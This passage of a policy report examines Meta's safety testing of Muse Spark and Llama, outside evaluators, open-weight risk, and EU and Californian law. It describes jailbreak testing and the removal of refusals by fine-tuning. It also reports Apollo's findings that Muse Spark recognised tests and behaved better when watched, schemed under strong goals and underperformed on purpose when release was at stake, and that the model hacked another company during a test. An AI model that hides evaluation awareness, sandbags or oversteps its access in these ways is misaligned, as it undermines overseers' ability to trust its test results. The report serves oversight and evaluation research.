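That work stops a score from being too high, but the framework's promise was mainly about the opposite problem, in which a model fails because of a fault the tester could easily have fixed. Meta gives its clearest account of failures in the section on CyberGym. Staff noticed that Muse Spark mostly read the source code and guessed at an input that would crash the program, while Claude compiled the program and watched what happened when it ran. Meta's instructions had listed the necessary tools, so Muse Spark could have done the same.

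An attacker might get a better result by telling Muse Spark to work as Claude did, but Meta does not report trying this. The model also finished early in the machine learning contests, where a user might get a better result by telling it to keep going. Meta treated both behaviours as limits on the model's ability. It may well have been right, but a second run with better instructions would have been stronger evidence.

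#### Safeguards and weapons tests

In its chemical and biological weapons tests, Meta used a helpful-only version of the model wherever refusals were likely to affect the results. That version still refused some of the most sensitive requests because Meta could not fully remove the effects of safety training. Meta reduced these refusals with further prompting and excluded the rest from the scores. It called the original refusal rate "non-trivial" but gave no figure. Bowen and colleagues had criticised something similar in Anthropic's reports.

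Meta ran the most sensitive of these tests on isolated computers and gave the model no tools. It acknowledged that the scores were therefore a lower bound, and that the model would probably do significantly better with internet access or uploaded documents. This limitation mattered less because Meta already rated the model "high risk" and required safeguards, but the same scores would be a poor basis for deciding that a model was safe to release without them.

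The report also comes close to what Bowen and colleagues asked for. Meta published Muse Spark's score on the virology test when run without the product's filters, then measured how often the finished product refused. Specialists had marked 63 of the questions as ones a model should not answer. Meta's product refused 86.7 per cent of these, compared with 47.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.6 per cent for GPT-5.4.

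Tests of safeguards can also be too easy. Meta tried five standard ways of getting round refusals, all fixed in advance, on a set of hazardous biology requests, and its product still refused more than 90 per cent of the time against each. On a broader set of forbidden requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns of conversation succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6 per cent of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different requests and the second is for the model without the product's extra protections. Meta said it might add adaptive attacks to its biology and chemistry tests.

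Meta did not test what people could do by fine-tuning Muse Spark for harmful purposes, because it assumed users would have no access to the weights. That assumption was reasonable for the closed product but does not hold for Muse Spark Open.

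## Testing by outside groups and governments before release

A company that tests its own model chooses the tests, judges the results and decides which ones to publish. It also stands to lose money if the results delay a launch. Outside testers can make up for some of this, depending on what the company lets them use and publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have let them examine many of their models before release. For Llama, Meta is known only to have hired people to attack the models and consulted specialists, though it brought in several outside groups for Muse Spark.

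### Four kinds of outside tester

Companies use phrases such as "third-party testing" for quite different arrangements. In one, the company hires red teamers to attack its model. They usually cover the subjects the company assigns and give it their findings, and the public learns only what the company decides to report. The outside firms that helped Meta attack Llama 2 worked under this arrangement. Such work can still improve a model. Meta reported that an outside team found a handful of ways past Muse Spark's safeguards, and that it fixed most of them in its product before launch.

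Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research use their own tests and draw their own conclusions. Some companies give them more access than customers get, such as a version of the model without refusal training or a record of its reasoning. In return, the evaluators accept confidentiality terms. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside groups need its approval to publish results of pre-release tests, but can publish freely about tests they run on the released product. METR has published under these terms and stated that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions.

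Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test models for the government. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI listed both, along with METR, as testers with no financial ties to it. OpenAI also said some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private, so officials may know much more about a model than the public does.

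After a model is released, anyone can test it and publish the results. Users of a closed model normally see only the version with safeguards. Some companies pay for reports of serious flaws, sometimes with restrictions. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a general method of getting past GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, but required participants to keep their prompts and findings confidential. People who download an open-weight model can examine its internal workings and publish what they find without asking its developer.

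### The closed developers' record

The team from the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 later became METR. In January 2025, METR reported preliminary results for an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a pre-release version of OpenAI's o1, with no strong evidence of dangerous abilities in either. METR had access to o3 for about three weeks before OpenAI released it in April 2025, and warned that it had tested the model quickly and with only simple agent software.

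Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the group's own assessments by date, with twelve entries for OpenAI, three for Anthropic and one for Meta (Muse Spark) between August 2024 and July 2026. Apollo reported in December 2024 that o1 was capable of basic scheming, and in May 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any leading model Apollo had studied. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo advised against releasing that version, and Anthropic kept working on the model before launch.

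Governments started later:

- **February 2024:** The UK institute announced that it had begun testing advanced systems before release, as Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) noted.
- **April 2024:** The institute tested models that were already public. AISI's *Fourth progress report* gives headline results on hacking, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomy.
- **June 2024:** Anthropic announced that the UK institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the US institute.
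- **August 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the US institute access to major new models before and after release.
- **November 2024:** The two institutes published a joint report on the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four weeks after Anthropic released it.
- **December 2024:** They published a joint report on o1, 13 days after its full release.

The institutes tested both models before release, but the results became public only afterwards. Both reports covered biology, hacking and software development, and the one on Claude also covered safeguards. The institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources.

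Outside groups still had little time to test models before release in 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each told the Future of Life Institute that the longest any outside group had spent with their latest model before release was between two and three weeks. Evaluators are also short of staff. METR did not formally evaluate GPT-5.5, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment.

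Paying outside testers can make them less independent. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and Google also pays its testers. Both companies say that payment does not depend on the results, but a group that relies on a few AI companies for work has reason to stay on good terms with them. Such a group can still withhold an opinion, as Apollo Research did in February 2026 when it declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

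Outside groups mostly run their own tests, which leaves the company's tests unchecked. The Future of Life Institute looked for companies that had hired independent experts to review their dangerous capability evaluations, including the original data and how the company interpreted it. It found no mention of such a review at any of the nine companies it graded. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor will mainly check whether the developers followed their own safety frameworks.

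### The record for Llama

Meta's documents describe a narrower range of outside help with Llama: hired red teamers for Llama 2, specialists who scored attack plans for Llama 3.1, and expert-designed tests for Llama 4. None of these documents names an independent evaluator or a government institute that tested the model before release.

The main public evidence on government access is an April 2024 Politico story. Politico reported, citing four people close to the matter, that neither Meta nor OpenAI had given the UK AI Safety Institute access to its next models for testing before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country and told Politico that "our principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute".

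The story is limited evidence that Meta refused access. It relies on unnamed sources, and a company that has not granted access may still be negotiating. It also came out three months before Llama 3.1 405B, so Meta could have changed its mind by then. OpenAI had not granted access in April either, but it signed an agreement with the US institute in August.

Meta was not part of the August agreements, despite what Clegg had said about the US institute. No public statement from Meta or either government shows that an institute tested Llama 3.1 or Llama 4 before release, or that Meta turned down a request. Apollo's list has no entry for Llama, but it also has none for Google, which named Apollo as a tester of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the list is incomplete and does not rule out that Apollo tested Llama. Meta may also have allowed other tests that nobody announced.

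### Whether scrutiny after release can replace early access

Meta's answer, in its 2025 framework, was that releasing a model lets the wider community assess it independently. As a claim about how closely outsiders can examine a model, this is right. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how much technical access they had given outside testers, and offered five levels:

1. the ordinary service, with its filters on
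2. the service with its filters off
3. a version without refusal training or filters
4. the ability to fine-tune the model without restrictions
5. direct access to the weights or to the calculations inside the model

Google chose the second level, and OpenAI and Meta chose the third. Anthropic did not answer the question. Anyone who downloads a Llama model has the fourth and fifth levels, with no deadline or confidentiality agreement.

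*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) examines whether Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024, can tell a test from real use. The researchers recorded the model's internal activations as it read examples of each, and trained a simple classifier on these activations to distinguish the two. The classifier also worked on prompts unlike those in its training data. When the researchers applied it to existing tests of deception, the results suggested that models may recognise many of the questions as tests.

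A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a tester who sees only its answers could easily miss this. Other researchers can also download the same weights and repeat the experiment, even years later.

The weakness of Meta's argument is that the study appeared in July 2025, seven months after Llama 3.3's release, when no finding could have led Meta to withhold the model.

Closed developers have more options than developers that release weights when a problem comes to light. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A developer can also hold back part of a closed model. *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reports that Meta launched the model in September but postponed its most intensive reasoning mode until it had finished more safety testing. People who have a model's weights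 can experiment with longer reasoning at any time.

Volunteers who examine open models study what interests them, and few have the expertise to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. They also get each model on the same day as anyone who wants to misuse it.

Scrutiny after release adds to outside access before release but cannot replace it. An open developer is unusually well placed to offer both. A closed developer may hesitate to let outsiders fine-tune a model or handle its weights, because it would lose control of the weights if they leaked. A leak would do much less damage to a company about to publish the weights, although it would still matter if the tests gave the company reason to cancel the release.

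The stronger objection is that there are too few evaluators to examine every open model, which is a reason to start with the most capable ones. Delaying a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B by two or three weeks would have been a modest burden.

### Muse Spark and the position in 2026

Meta told the Future of Life Institute that eight outside firms had worked on Muse Spark. Scale AI and Handshake AI tested how well it resisted harmful requests and attempts to get past its safeguards. Apollo Research tested for scheming, and Irregular tested hacking. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design helped Meta with biological risk, including working out the threats, designing tests and interpreting the results. Some of that work is closer to consulting than to independent evaluation.

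Scale AI is a surprising answer to a question about organisations with no financial or governance ties to Meta, because Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the research unit that built Muse Spark.

The table combines the companies' answers with details from their system cards.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) |
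|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | UK and US institutes | UK institute | None named | None named |
| Other testers | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular and others | None named | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Eight firms |
| Deepest access | No refusal training or filters | Pre-release versions, with full reasoning for some tests | Filters off | No refusal training or filters |
| Longest access | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Two to three weeks | Not stated |
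| Publication | By testers after company review; some findings private | By testers after company review | Company's summary | Not stated |

Meta gave outside testers as much technical access as OpenAI did, and more than Google did. It also finished its outside tests before its staff began using the model widely, while OpenAI finished its own after that point. But Meta did not say how long the testers had or whether they could publish their findings, so readers cannot judge how independent the work was.

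In July Meta let a small group of outside users try Muse Spark 1.1 before its general launch. Such trials can reveal problems, but they can't replace a planned evaluation. Planned evaluations can also go wrong. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another company during a test with Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

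#### Agreements with the US government

The clearest remaining gap between Meta and its rivals is in government testing. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow testing after release, and companies may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in force, on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

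Five of Meta's competitors now had public agreements with the US institute's successor, but Meta did not, even though it had described the institute as its main government contact two years earlier. An agreement does not guarantee a thorough test, and a company can share a model without announcing it.

#### What Apollo found

Independent evaluators can find reasons to doubt a model's test results, as Apollo did with Muse Spark. The model often recognised that it was being tested, and Apollo found the highest rate of this "evaluation awareness" it had seen in any model. Muse Spark called scenarios "alignment tests", mentioned Apollo by name, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was in a safety evaluation, which makes its good behaviour in those tests less reassuring.

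Meta reported that Apollo saw only limited scheming in realistic settings, but much more when it gave the model a strong goal and favourable conditions. Apollo also measured a 32 per cent underperformance rate when it told the model how its score would affect its release but gave it no goal. Apollo could not tell whether evaluation awareness had contributed to this result.

The model's scores fell significantly on two of six sets of chemical and biological questions when Meta put similar pressure on it. The average fall across all six was only two to four percentage points.

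Meta then checked whether awareness had distorted its own tests of the model's behaviour. A classifier read Muse Spark's reasoning and marked the attempts in which it suspected a test. Meta compared those attempts with the rest and found a statistically significant difference in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities:

| Test | Attempts with suspicion | Result with suspicion | Result without |
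|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer unanswerable questions (higher is better) | 8.5% | 82% | 57% |
| Inventing answers about missing images (lower is better) | 7.0% | 14% | 32% |
| Handling conflicting instructions (higher is better) | 6.8% | 87% | 82% |

The model behaved better in all three evaluations when it suspected a test. "Three in 20" makes the effect sound rarer than it was, because the 20 include evaluations in which the model showed no awareness of being tested and Meta had nothing to compare. Meta's comparison included ten evaluations.

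However, suspicion was too rare to change the overall scores much. Leaving out the suspicious attempts would lower the first result by about two percentage points. Meta also warned that another factor, such as the type of question, could explain both the suspicion and the better behaviour.

The larger uncertainty is whether the model suspected that it was being tested but never said so. Meta acknowledged that a model can act on such awareness without mentioning it. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that this will become harder to detect as models improve, because more capable ones are likely to be better at hiding their awareness. It noted that when developers grant access voluntarily, evaluators rely heavily on reading the model's reasoning.

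Open weights are an advantage here because they let researchers look inside a model for unspoken awareness, as some did with Llama 3.3 and others have been able to do with Muse Spark Open since October 2026. But Meta's survey answers cover only the closed Muse Spark, so they do not show which outsiders, if any, examined the open version before its release.

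## What assessments of open releases have covered and found

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers retrained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make them, and measured the result. In April 2026 Meta promised similar tests before any open release of a frontier model. Six months later it released the weights of Muse Spark Open. OpenAI could argue that its model was not very dangerous even without safeguards. Meta needs a different argument for its release, because it had already rated earlier versions of Muse Spark "high risk" without safeguards.

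### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. In July 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, postponed its planned open-weight model to allow more safety tests. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August, along with *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company.

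OpenAI asked how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become in the hands of a capable attacker, someone who knows how to train AI models, can collect specialist data and has a large computing budget. Its researchers played the attacker, using OpenAI's own training systems. They trained copies of the model to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible at hacking and at biology, with web access for the biology tasks.

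OpenAI then compared the retrained copies of gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models. It had judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability in biology and hacking, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. If the retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below that level too. To measure marginal risk, OpenAI also compared the retrained copies with open-weight models that people could already download, including two from Chinese companies, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

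The retrained copies did worse than o3 in both areas. In biology they did slightly better than existing open models on some tests, but OpenAI judged that the release would not substantially advance what people could already do with open weights. Outside experts, including METR, reviewed the method before release, and OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations. OpenAI wrote that the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

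A failure by OpenAI's own staff is fairly strong evidence, because few attackers could do better with the same model. But the argument depends on o3's rating, which OpenAI set itself. That spring the company described its models as close to the "High" level in biology, so o3 was probably only slightly below it. Training methods also improve, so an attacker in 2027 may get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did in 2025. The retraining covered only biology and hacking, so it did not test whether a determined user could make the model act independently for long periods.

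In its main documents on Llama, Meta does not report training a copy of the model to be better at a dangerous task, although its researchers removed refusals for the phishing simulation with Llama 3.

### Meta's rules for open weights

Meta said in April 2026 that its new framework applied to frontier models "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed". The risk levels are the same for all three, but the tests differ because Meta promises to match the tests to what users will be able to do with each type of release.

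| Form of release | Attacker Meta assumes when it tests safeguards | Effort to bring out hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside Meta | – | Tests of the base model |
| App or API without fine-tuning | A user with expert prompts and automated attacks | Agent software and tools added |
| Open weights, or API with fine-tuning | Someone who can also retrain the model | Fine-tuning added as well |

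The last row treats a closed model that customers can fine-tune the same way as an open one. This is sensible because an attacker can retrain either one, which is what matters for these tests. It also avoids the gap that Bowen and colleagues found in Google's tests of Gemini 1.5.

Meta's firmest commitment is that, if it is considering an open release, it "will engage in domain-specific capability training" to estimate the upper limit of what the model can do. For biology, this would mean training a copy of the model further on biology before testing it, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta does not set a minimum amount of training, so even a brief attempt could meet the commitment.

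The framework also defines when a model's hacking ability is too dangerous. A model is "high risk" if, for example, it completes one realistic attack on a company-sized network within ten attempts without setting off standard alarms. For an open release, Meta must also check whether a fine-tuned copy can do this. If a model reaches high risk, Meta promises to study whether the ability helps attackers or defenders more, and to consider other ways of giving defenders access to it. It also promises to retest the model with safeguards such as rate limits, identity checks and logs, though it could not impose any of these on a downloaded copy.

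Meta's example of adequate biological safeguards suits a closed product better than an open release. On one set of hazardous biology requests, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time under each of a range of standard attacks. Meta may raise these thresholds for riskier releases. But they measure resistance to clever prompts, and a model could meet both and still lose its refusals after a little retraining.

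Meta's framework counts an outcome as a catastrophic risk only if people cannot already bring it about "without access to general-purpose AI". Meta compares most of its hacking scenarios with a world that has no frontier AI. As written, the existence of an equally capable Chinese model therefore does not lower a model's rating from "high" to "moderate". Rivals' models matter more at the "critical" level, which a model can reach by enabling an attack that nothing else would make possible.

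Meta also promised to update a preparedness report "promptly" when a change alters its assessment of the risk, and gave a move from closed to open release as an example. It set no deadline and did not require the update to come out before the weights. Once the weights are out, readers can no longer influence the decision to release them.

### Muse Spark, from closed to open

#### Why Meta kept the first version closed

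In April, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk," meaning it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to a chemical or biological attack. The rating is not a finding that the model would have helped someone build a weapon.

Meta lowered the remaining risk with three kinds of safeguard: refusing dangerous requests, detecting and deterring people who kept making them, and monitoring behaviour over long periods for signs of a potential attacker. The second and third depend on Meta seeing what users do. If Meta had published the weights, only the refusals built into the model would have remained, and people could have removed those with further training.

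Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI research unit, gave safety as a reason for keeping Muse Spark proprietary. He said early training had revealed elevated risks, including biological ones, according to Particle.news' *Meta's AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, a summary of an interview with Bloomberg. His account matches the preparedness report. However, Meta was also pursuing paid AI products, according to the same summary, and a company that wants to sell access to a model has a commercial reason not to give it away.

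In October Wang gave a broader explanation. He said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, citing security and performance, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). That covers the more powerful Muse Wonder, which Meta kept closed. Meta could follow such a policy without having found any particular danger, so this explanation is weaker evidence that test results drove the decision.

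#### The model became more capable

By July Meta had a second reason for caution, because it could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1, without safeguards, had reached "high risk" for hacking as well as for chemical and biological weapons. The table shows how much the scores had changed since April and includes the newest OpenAI model in the July report for comparison.

| Test | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | GPT-5.5 |
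|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 49.7 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Reproducing software flaws (CyberGym) | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 |
| Realistic attacks on several computers (CyScenarioBench) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 |

Muse Spark 1.1 had nearly mastered the short exercises but almost always failed at realistic attacks, which GPT-5.5 handled far better. Its ability in biology had risen only a little, but from a level that already worried Meta.

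Meta based the July assessment on use through the API, which it treated as a cautious upper limit for the risk from all its own products. An open release goes beyond that limit because it lets users copy the model and alter it without the developer's help, which an API does not.

#### The open release

Meta's plans for the weights changed several times over the summer. In August it promised to release the weights of a Muse Spark version "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would open that model too (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October it released the weights of a modified version of Muse Spark 1.2, the model it had launched in August.

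Muse Spark 1.2 has 816 billion weights, about twice as many as Llama 4 Maverick, and uses 42 billion of them at a time. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta's engineers, adds that it shares a base model with Muse Spark 1.3. People who download 1.2 do not get the later training that turned that base into 1.3. Meta also arranged for TorchTitan, a public training tool, to support fine-tuning the model from the first day. Meta therefore expected and encouraged outsiders to retrain it, mostly for harmless purposes such as adapting it to a company's own code.

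Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. According to PyTorch, this was meant to make it harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", meaning without the filters and monitoring of Meta's own products. Meta said the results showed strong safeguards in every risk category it measured. Its announcement gives no figures, mentions no test of the model after fine-tuning, and leaves the details to the model card and the promised full report.

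The July report gives some idea of how a Muse model behaves without filters. Meta tested Muse Spark 1.1 with no protection beyond the model's own training on AgentHarm, which measures how often a model carries out harmful tasks that take several steps. It complied 3.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 20.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is a good result, and it suggests that Meta's safety training prevents much of the harmful behaviour that people might credit filters with preventing. But the tested model still had its safety training, which a downloaded copy may not keep for long.

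Meta assessed Muse Spark Open under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the third name for its safety framework in twenty months. Meta did not state in the announcement whether the new version keeps the April rules on fine-tuning, domain-specific training and attackers who can retrain a model.

#### How a "high risk" model could qualify for release

Meta's statement that Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release" is hard to interpret without the results. Under the April rules, Meta rates a model's ability before it applies safeguards, so extra safety training cannot lower that rating. If Muse Spark 1.2 was at least as capable as 1.1, which seems likely, its rating before safeguards was "high risk". Meta could release it only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "moderate or lower" even when attackers could retrain the model.

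The new safety training might withstand retraining, which would be a notable advance on the tamper-resistant models that Casper and colleagues reviewed.

Meta mentions only additional safety training for the open version. It may also have made that version less capable in dangerous areas, for instance by removing some of its knowledge of biology, as Stability AI removed material from Stable Diffusion's training data. But Meta would have had good reason to advertise a model that lacked the dangerous knowledge altogether.

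A third explanation is that the April framework lets Meta take account of attackers' costs and their access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. Retraining a model with 816 billion weights takes much more hardware than retraining a small one. That would put off many amateurs but would be less of an obstacle to the well-funded groups that also appear in Meta's threat scenarios.

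Meta may instead have decided that the release added little to the open models already available. The April baseline does not seem to allow that reasoning for a "high" rating, though the framework that replaced it might.

Each explanation would have to be supported by different evidence. If Meta claimed that the safeguards last, readers would need to see refusal rates after retraining and a description of how hard the testers tried. If Meta relied on the model's lower ability instead, readers would want to see how a copy trained to do well in biology and hacking scored compared with the best open alternative. OpenAI published the second kind of results on the day it released gpt-oss.

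### Whether the tests changed decisions

Assessments have mostly affected when companies released a model and in what form. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to run more tests and then released it. In 2023 Meta held back one size of Llama 2 because it lacked time for testing. Neither case shows a company cancelling a planned open release because it found a serious danger.

The closest example of test results changing a release decision is Muse Spark, released in April 2026. Meta had published the weights of its main language models for almost three years, but it kept Muse Spark closed after tests left it unable to rule out a danger. If Wang's account is right, the results changed Meta's decision, but its plans were already shifting, so it is hard to tell how much the tests mattered. Mark Zuckerberg had urged care about open releases in July 2025, and Meta had spent heavily on a research unit whose work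 it needed to turn into products.

The October release makes the April result look more like a postponement of open release. Meta released the weights of a later and probably more capable version six months after launching the first as a closed product. Careful assessment could still have succeeded if Meta used that time to address the danger, but readers can't tell whether it did without the results for the retrained model.

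### What the law asks

Neither the European Union nor California bans the release of powerful open-weight models, and both leave most of the testing to the developer. They differ in how far their rules take openness into account.

#### The EU's AI Act

The Act's main test for a general-purpose model is whether it poses "systemic risk", which is presumed if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Below that level, Article 53 excuses developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

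The exemption ends above that level, which Constantin describes as the point where frontier models start. Kitson notes that all the Act's requirements then apply whatever the licence, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

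A rough calculation shows where a model like Muse Spark Open might fall. The usual estimate of the calculations needed for a model's main training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in use at a time and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With 42 billion weights in use, the model would reach 10^25 after about 40 trillion tokens. Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, trained on roughly that many. Later training adds to the total, so Muse Spark Open could well be over the line. Llama 3.1 405B certainly was, at 3.8 × 10^25.

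Kitson's suggestion that the open release fits the EU AI Act's exemptions is doubtful, even if the model is below the systemic-risk threshold. The exemptions are for free and open-source licences, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use based on the number of users or require a separate commercial licence. Meta says its Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some have to pay or ask permission.

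In one respect, the EU AI Act leans towards treating open-weight models more strictly. Its preamble lists how a developer releases a model, and whether the model's safeguards can be removed, among the factors that affect systemic risk. Given that text, a developer that ignored fine-tuning would struggle to defend its risk assessment, although the Act does not require a particular test. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives more detail on how to comply, but Meta refused to sign it.

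#### California's SB 53

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role outside evaluators played. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

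The law has no exemption for open weights. It counts a model as deployed when others can use, modify or copy it, which covers a download as well as an API. Developers can put the summary in a model card, so they can publish a fuller report later without breaking the rule.

Publishing a model's weights slightly changes the developer's security duties under the law. The developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft, but this duty ends for any weights it publishes. The law also excludes harm from information that people can easily find without an AI model. This resembles the marginal-risk approach, but the law does not exclude harm that other AI models could already enable.

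By the same estimate, Muse Spark Open would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold in California's SB 53 through its main training alone. The law also counts later training, which can be extensive for a model built to carry out long tasks, but the model could still fall under the European rules and not the Californian ones.

| Treatment of open weights | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
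|---|---|---|
| Lighter | Fewer documents below the systemic-risk level | No duty to secure weights once published |
| Equal | Same testing and reporting duties above that level | Same framework, risk summary and incident reports |
| Stricter | Preamble counts removable safeguards as a factor in risk | No specific provision |

The same legal duties can still be harder for an open developer to meet. A company that runs its own model can check its records for serious incidents, but Meta will learn of misuse of a downloaded copy only if someone tells it. Neither law requires a developer to give outside testers the weights before release. Neither specifically requires the tests after fine-tuning that Meta promised in April, so on paper Meta's policy required more of an open release than the law did.

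### What critics of stricter testing reply

#### Cost

Worst-case testing is expensive. OpenAI needed its own training systems and specialists in two fields, and few universities could run similar tests on a model with several hundred billion parameters.

That is a good argument for limiting the requirement to the most capable models. It hardly applies to Meta, which had the staff to prepare fine-tuning software for Muse Spark Open.

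A less obvious drawback of the tests is that training a copy of a model to excel at biology or hacking makes it more dangerous than the one the company plans to publish. The company has to guard this copy and eventually destroy it. If the company doesn't do this training, though, the first person to attempt it will be someone outside the company.

#### Delay

In August, Meta promised to release the weights in "the coming weeks", and it released them about nine weeks later. Meta did not attribute the wait to safety testing, so nine weeks is at most a rough upper limit on the delay testing caused. A wait of that length can matter to a business planning to build on the model. Fortune (2026) observes that Llama gave Meta influence over the wider AI industry even while rivals earned more by selling access to their models. A company can lose such influence if developers settle on a competitor's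 model first.

Zuckerberg objects to more than lost time. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'* describes an interview in which he said he worried more about a few laboratories controlling very capable AI than about wide access to it, and criticised companies that train advanced models without releasing them. Kitson contrasts this with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed. The two positions are compatible if "releasing" includes closed products, since Zuckerberg was complaining about models that nobody outside the company can use. But then his argument does not support open weights in particular, or explain why a few weeks of testing before publishing them would be dangerous.

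Delaying a release also reduces its marginal risk, because other open models get closer in capability to the one Meta is holding back.

#### Chinese open models

The most influential reply in Washington is that strict testing by American companies achieves little when people can download strong Chinese models. Zuckerberg said in August that it would be "a mistake to restrict" the current open-source ecosystem, as Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* reported. Kitson reports that Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants it to stay centred in the United States. Wang also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and welcomes that.

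Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable US open-weight model, which doesn't rule out stronger ones from other countries. If an attacker can already get a better model from a Chinese company, withholding Meta's would protect hardly anyone.

But a model that is stronger overall may be weaker in the area that matters, as Muse Spark's uneven results in biology and hacking showed. The answer therefore depends on which open models Meta compares with its own, and in April Meta did not name the three it used.

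The argument from Chinese models is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from models already available. OpenAI showed how to test such a claim by comparing a retrained gpt-oss with specific Chinese models. It found a small difference and released the gpt-oss weights. Meta has more reason to make this comparison than OpenAI had, because in its own reports it rated earlier versions of Muse Spark at a risk level that gpt-oss did not reach even after retraining. Meta would also have to test some of the Chinese models itself, because their developers do not always publish safety results.
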